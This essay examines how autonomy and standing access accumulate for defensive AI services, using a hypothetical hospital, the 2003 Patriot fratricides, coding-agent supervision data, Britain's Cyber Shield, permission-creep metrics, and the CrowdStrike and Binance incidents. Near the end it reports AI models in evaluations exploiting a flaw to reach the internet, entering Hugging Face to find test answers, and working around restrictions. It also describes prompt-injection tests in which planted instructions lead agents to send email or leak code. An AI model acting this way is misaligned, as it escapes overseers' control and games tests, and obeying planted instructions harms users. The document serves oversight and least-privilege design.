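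Even a successful lawsuit usually stops only one kind of use. Hill's ruling keeps the evidence out of one prosecution but leaves the database intact. After EFF and the ACLU sued, the sheriff of Marin County, California, agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop sharing plate data with ICE and other agencies outside the state. Some cities have stopped collecting the data altogether. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, counted more than 80 that had cancelled their contracts or declined to renew them, amid protests and reports of officers using the cameras to stalk women. In May 2026 the council of El Cerrito, California, voted 3–2 not to renew. The city gave up whatever help the cameras had provided with stolen cars, and cameras in other towns still record its residents when they drive past.

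## How services gain the right to act without approval

A service that only reads a hospital's network traffic records doesn't interrupt any machines. Disconnecting a machine can stop a medical scan halfway through, so the technician's approval matters more for that action. A board can remove the approval step with a single vote, but the step can also stay in the rules while the technician pays less and less attention to it.

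### From advising to acting alone

A service's right to act can grow in four steps. The table shows what each step means when the hospital's service finds an infected machine at three in the morning.

| Step | What the service does | If the technician is asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Reports the machine so that a technician can disconnect it | The machine stays connected |
| Act after approval | Prepares the disconnection and waits for a yes | The machine stays connected |
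| Act unless stopped | Announces the disconnection and goes ahead after a minute if nobody objects | The machine goes offline |
| Act alone | Disconnects the machine at once and logs it | The machine goes offline |

The biggest change comes when the service no longer waits for approval, because the technician's silence then counts as consent. Formally, a person still supervises every disconnection, but the share they can review depends on the number of notices. Suppose the technician needs 30 seconds to judge each one. On a quiet night with four notices, an alert technician can judge them all. If a worm sets off 200 notices in ten minutes, the technician can judge only 20, and the service carries out the other 180 disconnections without review. The hospital therefore loses most of its supervision during the emergency, even though nobody has changed the setting.

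The usual labels for these steps can mean different things. In August 2026 Britain's NCSC issued interim guidance on AI agents, which advises operators to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing technical controls. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the guidance's three levels as agents that only suggest (a human "in the loop"), agents that act with a person approving each step ("on the loop"), and agents that act alone ("out of the loop"). Military writers, however, commonly use "on the loop" for a person who can stop a system but doesn't have to approve what it does, a level missing from Heaton's list. Two board members could therefore both vote to keep a technician "on the loop" but disagree about whether the system may act without the technician's approval.

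Some operators now let software give the approval. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex that passes certain final approvals to a separate reviewer agent. A reviewer agent would suit the hospital's night shift, since it doesn't get tired and might catch mistakes that a sleepy technician would miss. But it may miss the same things as the first agent, for example if neither has a record that a certain machine runs a scanner. If only the reviewer agent approves a disconnection, no person has considered it, and the hospital has in effect let its service act alone with an extra automated check.

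### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The American Patriot is a fast, automatic air defence system supervised by people. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and in automatic mode a Patriot battery can fire unless the crew intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 Hornet on 2 April, killing three airmen.

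In the first case, the computer classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the aircraft's identification equipment gave no reply. A British military inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew chose to fire, but nearly all their evidence came from the computer whose classification they were supposed to check.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes the second case in *Army of None* (2018). The radar showed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready. The officer meant to prepare for a shot, and no one intended the order as approval to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

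The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the Patriot batteries' procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Automatic procedures suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few missiles and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

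The same arithmetic applies to the hospital. Suppose it has 2,000 machines, and its service automatically disconnects 95 percent of the infected ones and 1 percent of the healthy ones. At the height of an attack, with 400 machines infected, it disconnects 380 infected machines and 16 healthy ones, so about 4 percent of its disconnections are mistakes. When only 20 machines are infected, it disconnects 19 of them and about 20 healthy ones, so about half of its disconnections are mistakes, even though the software's error rates haven't changed. Automatic disconnection is therefore most accurate during the emergency that leads the hospital to adopt it, and a board that judges it by its record during the attack will overestimate how accurate it will be afterwards.

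The comparison with Patriot has limits. The hospital can tolerate many more errors than a Patriot crew can, because a technician can reconnect a machine but nobody can undo a missile strike. The Patriot batteries also did well against the ballistic missiles they were there to stop, so their record isn't a case against automatic defence.

### How people supervise coding agents

The best recent figures on how people approve the actions of AI services come from software development. Nobody has published comparable figures for defenders during attacks. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Some came through Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, and others through the interface that lets customers build their own agents. The study could follow whole sessions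 only in Claude Code. For customers' agents, it covered only single actions, such as running a command, without what came before or after. To protect privacy, a model classified the records and the researchers did not read them.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, about 20 percent of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

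The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January. In later data from the software analytics firm Jellyfish, the longest 0.1 percent of sessions lasted more than an hour. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, reports that more than 80 percent of long-running turns had little supervision.

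Anthropic has also reported that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. We can't tell from this figure alone whether users have stopped reading the prompts. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 70 of them deserve a refusal. A careful user who refuses those 70 accepts 93 percent of the requests. A careless user who refuses 70 at random also accepts 93 percent, but stops only about five of the bad requests and lets the other 65 through.

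### Fading scrutiny or better supervision

These figures may mean that scrutiny fades over time. People who see hundreds of harmless requests stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue, and eventually switch the requests off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* leans toward this reading, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even when users interrupt 9 percent of turns, the other 91 percent run without intervention.

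Anthropic prefers a second reading, that users learn to supervise better. A newcomer who approves every action in advance has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's follow-up study of about 400,000 sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives this some support. In a typical session, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. Users who seemed to be experts in the task set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with five for novices. The experts were also more likely to rescue a session that ran into trouble.

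The reasons people gave for interrupting weaken the second reading. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Much of this is ordinary steering, so a rise in it does not show that users catch more dangerous actions.

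Among customers' agents, a person seemed to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as finding unknown security flaws. This is partly because approving each step becomes tedious when there are many. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions may make up for some of the lost supervision, but they only protect a hospital if someone is available to answer them.

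The rise in automatic approval may also overstate how much individual users' trust grows. People who dislike handing over control may give up on Claude Code early, so those who reach 750 sessions could have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic points out that part of the shift may come from users changing a default that never suited them.

The figures show clearly that approval declines with experience, but they are much weaker evidence that anything equally protective replaces it. Neither study measured what share of harmful actions people stop under each kind of supervision, which researchers would need to know to settle the question. The hospital could measure this itself by mixing in a few false requests that a technician should refuse and counting how many get through.

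### What coding cannot show about emergencies

Programmers can usually test an agent's work before anyone relies on it. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that people may behave differently in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Only 0.8 percent of actions by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. But a defensive service acts on live systems, and if it interrupts a patient's scan, the interruption can't be undone.

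The programmer also sets the pace. If Claude Code makes mistakes, the programmer can stop it and return later, and no attacker is trying to make the damage worse. In an attack on the hospital, the intruder controls how many alerts arrive and may deliberately trigger false ones to wear the technician out. Interrupting a coding agent delays the work by a few minutes, but pausing a defensive service may let an infection through, which gives a technician with doubts a reason not to voice them.

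These differences might lead a frightened technician to approve everything, or to watch more closely than a programmer would, and we can't tell from the coding studies which is more likely. The studies do show that many programmers gave up approval within a few months of ordinary work, without any emergency. By the time a crisis comes, the staff of a hospital that has run its service for a year may already have stopped checking most of its requests.

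### Britain's Cyber Shield

Britain plans to rely less on human approval in its national cyber defence. Its security minister outlined a national cyber shield in April 2026. In May the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent signals intelligence agency, called it a blueprint for a defence that would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. On 7 July the NCSC said that "red" agents would probe networks for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended them, both without necessarily needing a person to intervene.

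Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes the plan's six functions. The descriptions don't include rules on approval, so the right-hand column of this table is an inference.

| Planned function | Action rights it seems to need |
|---|---|
| Scan important British internet addresses and combine the results | Advise |
| Share findings between organisations, so that agents can contain threats others have met | Advise at first, then act |
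| Find and mitigate flaws through automated workflows | Depends on whether a person approves each fix |
| Block threats across the country, such as known malicious domains | Act alone, but only in one narrow way |
| Make significant changes to systems in real time, reliably and explainably | Act alone, or unless stopped |
| Let agents work together securely, for one organisation or for the whole country | None directly, but national operations depend on it |

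The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC admits that some functions need significant research progress. In its July plan, it promised to "test, iterate, scale" but gave no timetable.

A pilot in British government departments is far from letting AI act without approval. AI models searched the departments' public code for flaws, but each finding still had to go through the usual review and patching. *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of the pilot, warns that finding a flaw isn't the same as fixing it. The next phase will add departments and models and extend the search to code that is not public, but the account doesn't mention letting the AI make repairs on its own.

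It isn't clear who would set the limits on the agents. The Record reports that they would work under the control of the organisations that own the networks. Computer Weekly also mentions limits set by government bodies or regulators, and agents that could run national operations. A hospital that sets its own limits can restore the approval step at any time. But if a national agent blocks a domain that the hospital's laboratory uses to send results, the hospital may have to ask another organisation to unblock it while doctors wait for the results.

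The practitioners who spoke to Computer Weekly welcomed the idea but doubted it would work as quickly as its planners hope. Michael Adjej of the security firm Illumio said old equipment and slow patching would stop most organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. Michael Jepson of another firm, CybaVerse, said many breaches come from weak passwords and poor configuration, a point similar to Hutchins's case for familiar defences.

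From the beginning, the government has wanted Cyber Shield's agents to act on their own, and it has said so publicly, so the programme is not a case of mandate creep so far. Mandate creep could still come from expanding the programme through small tests, because each successful test can become the baseline for the next. Moving from finding flaws to repairing them on live systems is a big enough change to need its own review that includes someone from outside the programme.

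### Official caution about acting alone

In September, two and a half months after setting out the July plan, the NCSC published a post by Dave Chismon that advises defenders not to rely on agentic defence yet. As Martin reports, Chismon wrote that the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use is still unsolved. He advises organisations to start with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and to keep improving their security in traditional ways. The post is about the present and doesn't contradict the plan, which describes a future system. But a hospital board that reads only the plan could easily conclude that the government wants it to stop requiring approval now.

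The post lists five things to consider before automating an action: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. In the hospital, these vary by machine. Disconnecting an office computer for an hour affects little else and does little harm, and a technician can undo it. Disconnecting a monitor in intensive care is just as easy to reverse, but a patient could die before anyone does. The hospital could therefore let its service act alone on office computers but still require approval on the wards. This would solve most of the speed problem without putting the most vulnerable patients at risk, provided the service has a correct list of where each machine is.

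Agencies from all the Five Eyes countries recommend stricter limits on what agents should do. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the hospital's service from the first day.

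In one of the guidance's invented scenarios, action rights grow without any emergency. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks the permissions only at installation. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the attacker is acting under the trusted agent's name. Similarly, a log of automatic disconnections at the hospital may not reveal who caused them.

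In August 2026, the agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). The United States was not a co-author. The agencies suggest that AI could carry out several prepared responses at once, at machine speed, while people keep control of high-impact decisions (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They also want a person to approve any "high impact or state-changing" action. Disconnecting a machine changes its state, so a literal reading would require a person to approve every disconnection. It is unclear how much of the response could then run at machine speed.

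Operators will have to decide which actions count as high-impact and so need approval. According to the security news site CyberScoop, the Five Eyes agencies want system designers, not the agent, to make that decision. This is a sensible rule against an AI approving its own work, but it gives less protection against the operator. A hospital under attack can reclassify disconnection as routine, then stop requiring approval for it and still claim to follow the guidance.

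The NCSC's summary of the Five Eyes advice, reprinted by New Business, is better on this point. It says that organisations should decide who can stop an agent before connecting it to real systems, and that those people need the power and the incentive to intervene. Few organisations reward an employee for halting a defence that might have been working. SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* reports that, under the August interim guidance, operators should keep reassessing an agent's autonomy against the risk they are willing to accept. Reassessment would catch a change the hospital made in a hurry, if it was done by someone other than the person who made the change.

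### When the alarm is about the AI itself

During 2026 some operators took access away from AI systems. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyber attacks, with the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in software OpenAI was running and used it to reach the internet. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, to look for the test answers. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

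OpenAI and Anthropic both cut their models' internet access in the autumn. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

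These cases suggest that an operator's response depends on the kind of alarm. An attack from outside makes wider powers for the AI look more valuable. In the model of the hospital group, this kind of alarm raises the chance of attack. When an AI system itself causes the trouble, its powers look more dangerous, and the operator can't easily pass on the blame. In the model, this raises both the harm to others and the share of that harm the group counts as its own. An operator could respond sensibly to both kinds of alarm by widening an AI's powers after one and narrowing them after the other, all within a few months.

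Two companies in one autumn are weak evidence for a general rule, though. Both were restricting training and tests, which no customer depended on for protection. OpenAI gave up eleven days of work on its best models, but a hospital that cuts back its security service during an attack risks much more. Defensive services also kept spreading after the summer's incidents. Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its security products in August, a month after the Hugging Face incident. Britain kept Cyber Shield too, and the NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), part of its annual review, still describes a programme to build agents for detection, analysis and response.

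Governments reacted to the incidents mainly by asking for slower expansion. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the OpenAI test on 24 July by advising organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and to increase autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards improve. In the same notice, it called agentic AI a potentially powerful aid to defenders. The directorate thus treated growing autonomy as the expected course and the incident as a reason to increase it more carefully.

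A hospital could face both kinds of alarm on the same night, with ransomware spreading just as the service cuts off a healthy monitor in intensive care. The board will probably respond to whichever problem it can see more clearly, which is likely to be the attack, because ransomware displays a demand for money. The wrongly disconnected monitor looks like one more of the night's many failures. The board may never learn that the service caused it unless somebody compares the service's log with the list of machines that were actually infected.

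## How temporary access becomes permanent

After the attack, technicians clean and reconnect the hospital's last infected machine, and the board ends its daily morning meetings. The security service still has every permission it received during the emergency. On the second night, for example, a network manager gave it an administrator's password for the pharmacy system, where the ransomware had reached two computers. The service hasn't used the password since, but it now has standing access, meaning permission that stays usable when no current task requires it. This access continues without the yearly notice needed to keep a national emergency in force.

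### Why nobody removes it

During an attack, the reason to grant access is clear, and somebody on duty can usually do it. Revoking the access afterwards is rarely anyone's job. The incident team breaks up once the wards are working, and the network manager goes back to ordinary requests. The pharmacy may not know that the service has the password. The security department knows, but its managers are held responsible for successful attacks, not for leaving unused passwords active.

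Removing the access might also break something. Since the attack, a technician may have started running the pharmacy's nightly backup through the service's account because that account happened to work. If nobody wrote this down, the surest way to find out is to cancel the password and see what fails. A failed backup would be easy to trace to the person who cancelled the password, but nobody would notice a theft that the cancellation prevented.

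An unused permission also seems to have no downside. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) observe that excess authority persists because its holders never exercise most of it. They add that AI agents rarely get any information about the cost of the authority they hold, and agents don't seem to limit themselves unprompted. In a 544-scenario test they cite, six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than the job needed in over 30 percent of cases. Parkinson and colleagues want to charge agents for access they hold but don't use, but have not yet tested the idea.

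The cost of keeping the password is a risk of future loss, so the hospital is never billed for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers have a 1 in 200 chance each year of taking over the service and using its pharmacy password to do $20 million of damage. Keeping the password then has an expected cost of $100,000 a year. If cancelling it has a 1 in 50 chance of breaking something worth $500,000, cancelling has a one-time expected cost of $10,000, so the hospital should cancel it.

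People sometimes keep broad access because they expect to need it again. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Its user asks for a summary of the open issues in one code repository, which takes two read-only tools. An older type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. A token limited to reading one repository would be safer, but it would not be enough if a later task involved repairing code or using another repository. Security researchers have reported that a malicious instruction in a public repository could lead an assistant with broad access to publish its user's private code.

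### Measuring what stays usable

Checking each action an agent takes can't detect that old permissions are accumulating, because every action may still be legitimate. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the permissions an agent could use at each step of a job, whether or not it uses them.

Their main measure is Capability-Step Exposure, or CSE. Let Aₜ be the set of permissions usable just before step t, and Pₜ the smallest set that the step needs. For a job of n steps,

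CSE = |A₁ − P₁| + |A₂ − P₂| + … + |Aₙ − Pₙ|

The minus sign removes the needed permissions from the set, and the vertical bars give the number that remain. Residual Privilege Debt (RPD) is the number of permissions still usable after the last step.

Suppose the hospital's service deals with an infected machine in five steps. The service gets each permission when a step first requires it, and never loses any of them.

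| Step | Permission needed | Permissions usable | Usable but not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the infected machine | Read traffic records | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Check what the machine is for | Read the equipment list | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Save evidence | Copy the machine's files | 3 | 2 |
| 4. Cut the machine off | Disconnect machines | 4 | 3 |
| 5. Tell the technicians | Send messages | 5 | 4 |

The CSE is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and the RPD is 5. If the hospital grants all five permissions at the start, four are unnecessary at every step, so the CSE rises to 20 and the RPD stays at 5. If it also grants three permissions that the job never needs (reading staff email, deleting files and changing the firewall), seven are unnecessary at every step, so the CSE is 35 and the RPD is 8. If each permission expires at the end of its step, both scores are zero.

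Yu and colleagues compared the same four arrangements on 12 workflows they wrote themselves, four each for data storage, communication and cloud operations. Each workflow has four to seven steps. The table shows their averages next to the hospital's scores.

| Arrangement | Hospital CSE | Hospital RPD | Mean CSE, 12 workflows | Part of that CSE kept after last use | Mean RPD, 12 workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
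| Full access | 35 | 8 | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Fixed task scope, granted at the start | 20 | 5 | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Access added on demand | 10 | 5 | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Access leased for one step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fixed task scope has twice the CSE of access on demand only because it grants permissions before the agent needs them. All the arrangements without leases leave the same amount of access in place after its last use. An operator who switches from fixed task scope to access on demand can therefore halve the CSE without removing any outdated permissions. Of these measures, the amount of access kept after its last use comes closest to measuring mandate creep.

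The test's design guaranteed the zero result for leases. Yu and colleagues told the lease system exactly what access each step needed, and permissions that always expire after their step can't accumulate. A real operator would have to work out what each step needs, and mistakes would either leave extra access in place or stop the work.

No live agent took part in the comparison either. A program replayed fixed lists of requests under each arrangement, once normally and once with a simulated attack, for a total of 96 runs. The averages for fixed scope and on-demand access depend only on the number of steps. Every step needs one new permission, so a job of n steps has a CSE of n(n − 1) under fixed scope and half that on demand. The twelve workflows are spread evenly over lengths of four to seven steps, so the averages are exactly 26 and 13. The score for full access depends mostly on how many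 unnecessary permissions the researchers put on their lists. The comparison is a sound check of the counting method, but as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, it provides no evidence of how much old access real services keep.

In a separate test, a small language model, Qwen2 7B, handled a simulated email job. It read a message, drafted a reply, sent it and archived the original. In half of the 24 runs, a delivery receipt contained a planted instruction to send a second email to an outside address. The model tried to obey all 12 times. The second email went out in the nine runs where the model could still use its permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. The model finished its legitimate work in every run. Repeated runs of each arrangement had the same result, so the test amounts to one clear example. The model had needed permission to send email a moment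 earlier, so someone reviewing the original grant would have found nothing wrong.

Like least privilege, both measures compare permissions with the assigned job without assessing the job itself, so adding a task such as watching for stolen medicines would make the pharmacy password a needed permission and improve the score. The RPD is counted after the last step, so it can't be counted if the hospital never declares the attack over. It also doesn't include time, so five permissions left in place for a day count the same as five left for ten years, although the five steps may have taken only ten minutes. The hospital would learn more from a list showing when each permission was last needed for a task and who can cancel the permission.

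### How much access goes unused

Parkinson and colleagues support their case with two figures from real systems. Cloud identities used only 1 percent of their permissions, and 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Both figures can be traced to a source, but neither measures temporary access that became permanent.

The 1 percent figure comes from a Microsoft (2023) post announcing new security features. The post summarises Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which drew on more than 500 risk assessments. More than 60 percent of identities, meaning people's accounts or pieces of software with their own access, had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Software identities outnumbered people ten to one.

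The report doesn't explain how Microsoft calculated the average, and the large number of possible permissions probably lowers it. Microsoft counted over 40,000, and more than half of the identities were "super admins" with access to all of them. An administrator who used 400 of them would be using only 1 percent. Microsoft also sold a product for finding unused permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) puts the share used in 2023 at 2 percent and rates half of the granted permissions as high-risk.

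Other vendors found similar gaps. In 2022 the security company Permiso reported that users and roles used 5.3 percent of their permissions, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud apps still demand way more privileges than they use*. Tools that check cloud systems for security weaknesses, the closest example in these figures to a protective service, used 11 percent. An earlier survey by the company CloudKnox found that at least 90 percent of identities used no more than 5 percent of their permissions. That survey adds little independent support for Microsoft's figure, because Microsoft bought CloudKnox in 2021.

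The GitHub figure comes from an academic paper, *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which examined 447,238 workflows, automatic jobs such as testing new code. GitHub gave every workflow permission to change the repository unless a developer chose otherwise, and only about 900 workflows, or 0.2 percent, set their permissions at all. The 99.8 percent is essentially the share that kept the default. GitHub introduced the setting in April 2021 and the data ended that July, so developers had about three months to use it. The researchers assumed that workflows shouldn't be able to change code and did not check what each one needed.

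In 2023 GitHub made read-only access the default for new organisations and personal repositories. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2 percent of workflows still declared no permissions. That omission does much less harm where the new default applies. Changing the default works well because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to act, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. *Granite* (2025) applies a stricter test, under which a job has too much access if any step has a permission that only another step needs.

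These figures show that organisations tolerate a lot of unused access in ordinary times. Much of it was probably too broad from the start. To find out how much comes from emergencies, researchers would need to know why somebody granted each permission and when a task last required it.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Standing access can do damage even without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting intrusions, on Windows computers around the world. Part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. The update, a small file with instructions for recognising an attack technique, referred to 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one.

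CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so a technician had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. In a 2025 *JAMA Network Open* paper, Jeffrey Tully and colleagues studied the internet-connected services of 2,232 American hospitals and detected disruption at 759. CrowdStrike rejected the findings because the researchers had not confirmed them with the hospitals.

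Falcon's access was permanent from the start, because customers had bought lasting protection rather than help in an emergency. But they had also given CrowdStrike a permanent right to change how a program behaved in the core of their machines. Customers could run an older version of Falcon while others found the faults in the newest one, but they could not delay the small files that changed its behavior. CrowdStrike sent those files to everyone at once so that protection against a new attack would arrive quickly.

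CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages and lets customers choose how soon they receive them. Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually. In 2025 it also began giving some of them early access to a version of Windows that lets their products run outside the kernel, where a similar error would be more likely to crash one program than the whole computer. Outside companies had long had kernel access partly because of competition rules. In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission that rival security products would get the same access to Windows as its own.

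Even with these changes, protection remains permanent, because security software still runs all day and receives updates from its maker. The changes reduce the harm from a single mistake but slow updates somewhat. If a company sends an update in four waves an hour apart, the last customers wait three hours for protection, but they may also have three hours' warning of a fault.

### The Binance theft

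In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denied it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes in detail the account that Binance published.

In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets, where it keeps customers' currency, downloaded a tampered tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what work he and his colleagues did. In September they offered a second engineer a fake job and got him to download malware disguised as a coding test. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of the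 first engineer and another wallet developer. On the first engineer's machine they found a token that let its holder deploy software. Nine days later they used his stolen credentials to run a malicious program. In four minutes they took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, and then they took other currencies.

None of these accounts explains what the AI tool was for or what permissions it had. Either the tool could already reach colleagues' machines from an ordinary engineer's computer, or the attackers found a flaw that let it do so. Binance rebuilt the tool and its access controls afterwards, which suggests the controls were part of the problem. We can't tell whether the tool's access had grown over time, so the theft is stronger evidence of the danger of far-reaching internal tools than of mandate creep.

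The deployment token is a more familiar weakness. A token that expired within an hour would have been useless to someone who copied it and came back days later. But the attackers controlled the engineer's machine and might have waited there for the next one. A shorter-lived token would have made the theft harder and perhaps easier to notice, but might not have prevented it. Binance had rightly cancelled the engineer's old credentials in June, but he received new ones because his job required them.

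Taking away the attackers' access to Binance was slow. Suspending withdrawals didn't stop every transfer. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the company had to build new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations during the theft. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets were later frozen or intercepted. A hospital that has never tried to cancel its service's passwords could lose similar time when it needs to.

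After the attack, Binance cancelled engineers' credentials and tokens, tightened controls on the wallets, and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. The expansion may well be sensible, since the company says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. But an attack that passed through one AI tool has led to wider use of others, and somebody will have to decide what data those tools may access and how long they may keep it.

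### The case for standing access

The best reason to keep access in place is that the service can act immediately. Against a worm as fast as SQL Slammer, waiting for permission to disconnect machines is no better than waiting for a technician's approval. The system that grants temporary access may also fail in the attack. If ransomware locked the hospital's login server, a service that relied on that server could not renew its permissions.

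Microsoft advises its customers to keep at least two emergency accounts with permanent administrator rights, in case normal sign-in fails. Nearly all of these accounts' permissions would count as unused in Microsoft's 2023 figures, so a low rate of use doesn't prove that access is unnecessary.

Strict limits can also backfire. Parkinson and colleagues warn that narrow permissions lead to more approval requests and that people tend to grant broad increases so they can get on with their work. If a hospital cancels all access after each incident, a tired manager may grant full access during the next one to avoid answering ten separate requests.

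The hospital can roughly weigh readiness against risk using the earlier figures, which put the expected cost of keeping the pharmacy password at $100,000 a year. If waiting for a new password during an attack would add $1 million to the damage, a 5 percent chance of attack in a year makes readiness worth $50,000, so the hospital should cancel the password. At a 50 percent chance, readiness is worth $500,000, and the hospital should keep the password as long as the risk of misuse stays the same. But if attackers are already inside the network and misuse becomes ten times as likely, the expected cost rises to $1 million a year, which is more than readiness is worth even at the height of the crisis.

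The answer depends on the permission. The hospital has a good case for letting the service keep its traffic records and its permission to disconnect office computers, because it needs both from the first minute of an attack. The pharmacy password is more dangerous for the service to hold and less urgently needed. The hospital could cancel it after the attack and keep a new one in a sealed envelope in the pharmacy, for the pharmacist on duty to open if the service needs access again.

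## Technical limits and how an operator can undo them

A determined manager can get the password from the envelope in the pharmacy, but the manager has to go there, the pharmacist has to hand it over, and anyone can see afterwards that somebody opened the envelope. Other technical limits work in much the same way. A hospital can nearly always remove a limit it has put on its service, so a limit's usefulness depends on how long removing it takes, how many people have to help and who would notice.

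### What each limit costs to remove

The table lists six limits, roughly from the easiest to remove to the hardest. The times are guesses for a hospital, not measurements.

| Limit | Example in the hospital | Time to remove | People needed | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The service's instructions tell it not to read staff email | A minute | One | Nobody, unless the hospital keeps old versions |
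| Settings switch | The software waits for a technician's approval | Minutes | One administrator | Anyone who reads the settings log |
| Credential never issued | The service has no account on the email system | Hours | The security department and the email team | The email team |
| Approval keys held by separate organisations | The hospital and the regional health authority must both sign before the service acts on a ward | Minutes to days, depending on the authority | At least two, with different employers | Both organisations |
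| Model trained for one task only | The model can only label traffic as infected or healthy | Days or weeks | Several specialists, or a new supplier | Technical staff and whoever pays |
| No physical connection | The infusion pumps have no network link | Days for a proper link | Someone on the ward with equipment | Anyone who sees the new cable |

A written instruction can fail even if nobody removes it. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude sometimes worked around restrictions when it should have stopped. A settings switch is more reliable because other software enforces it, but one administrator acting alone can still change it.

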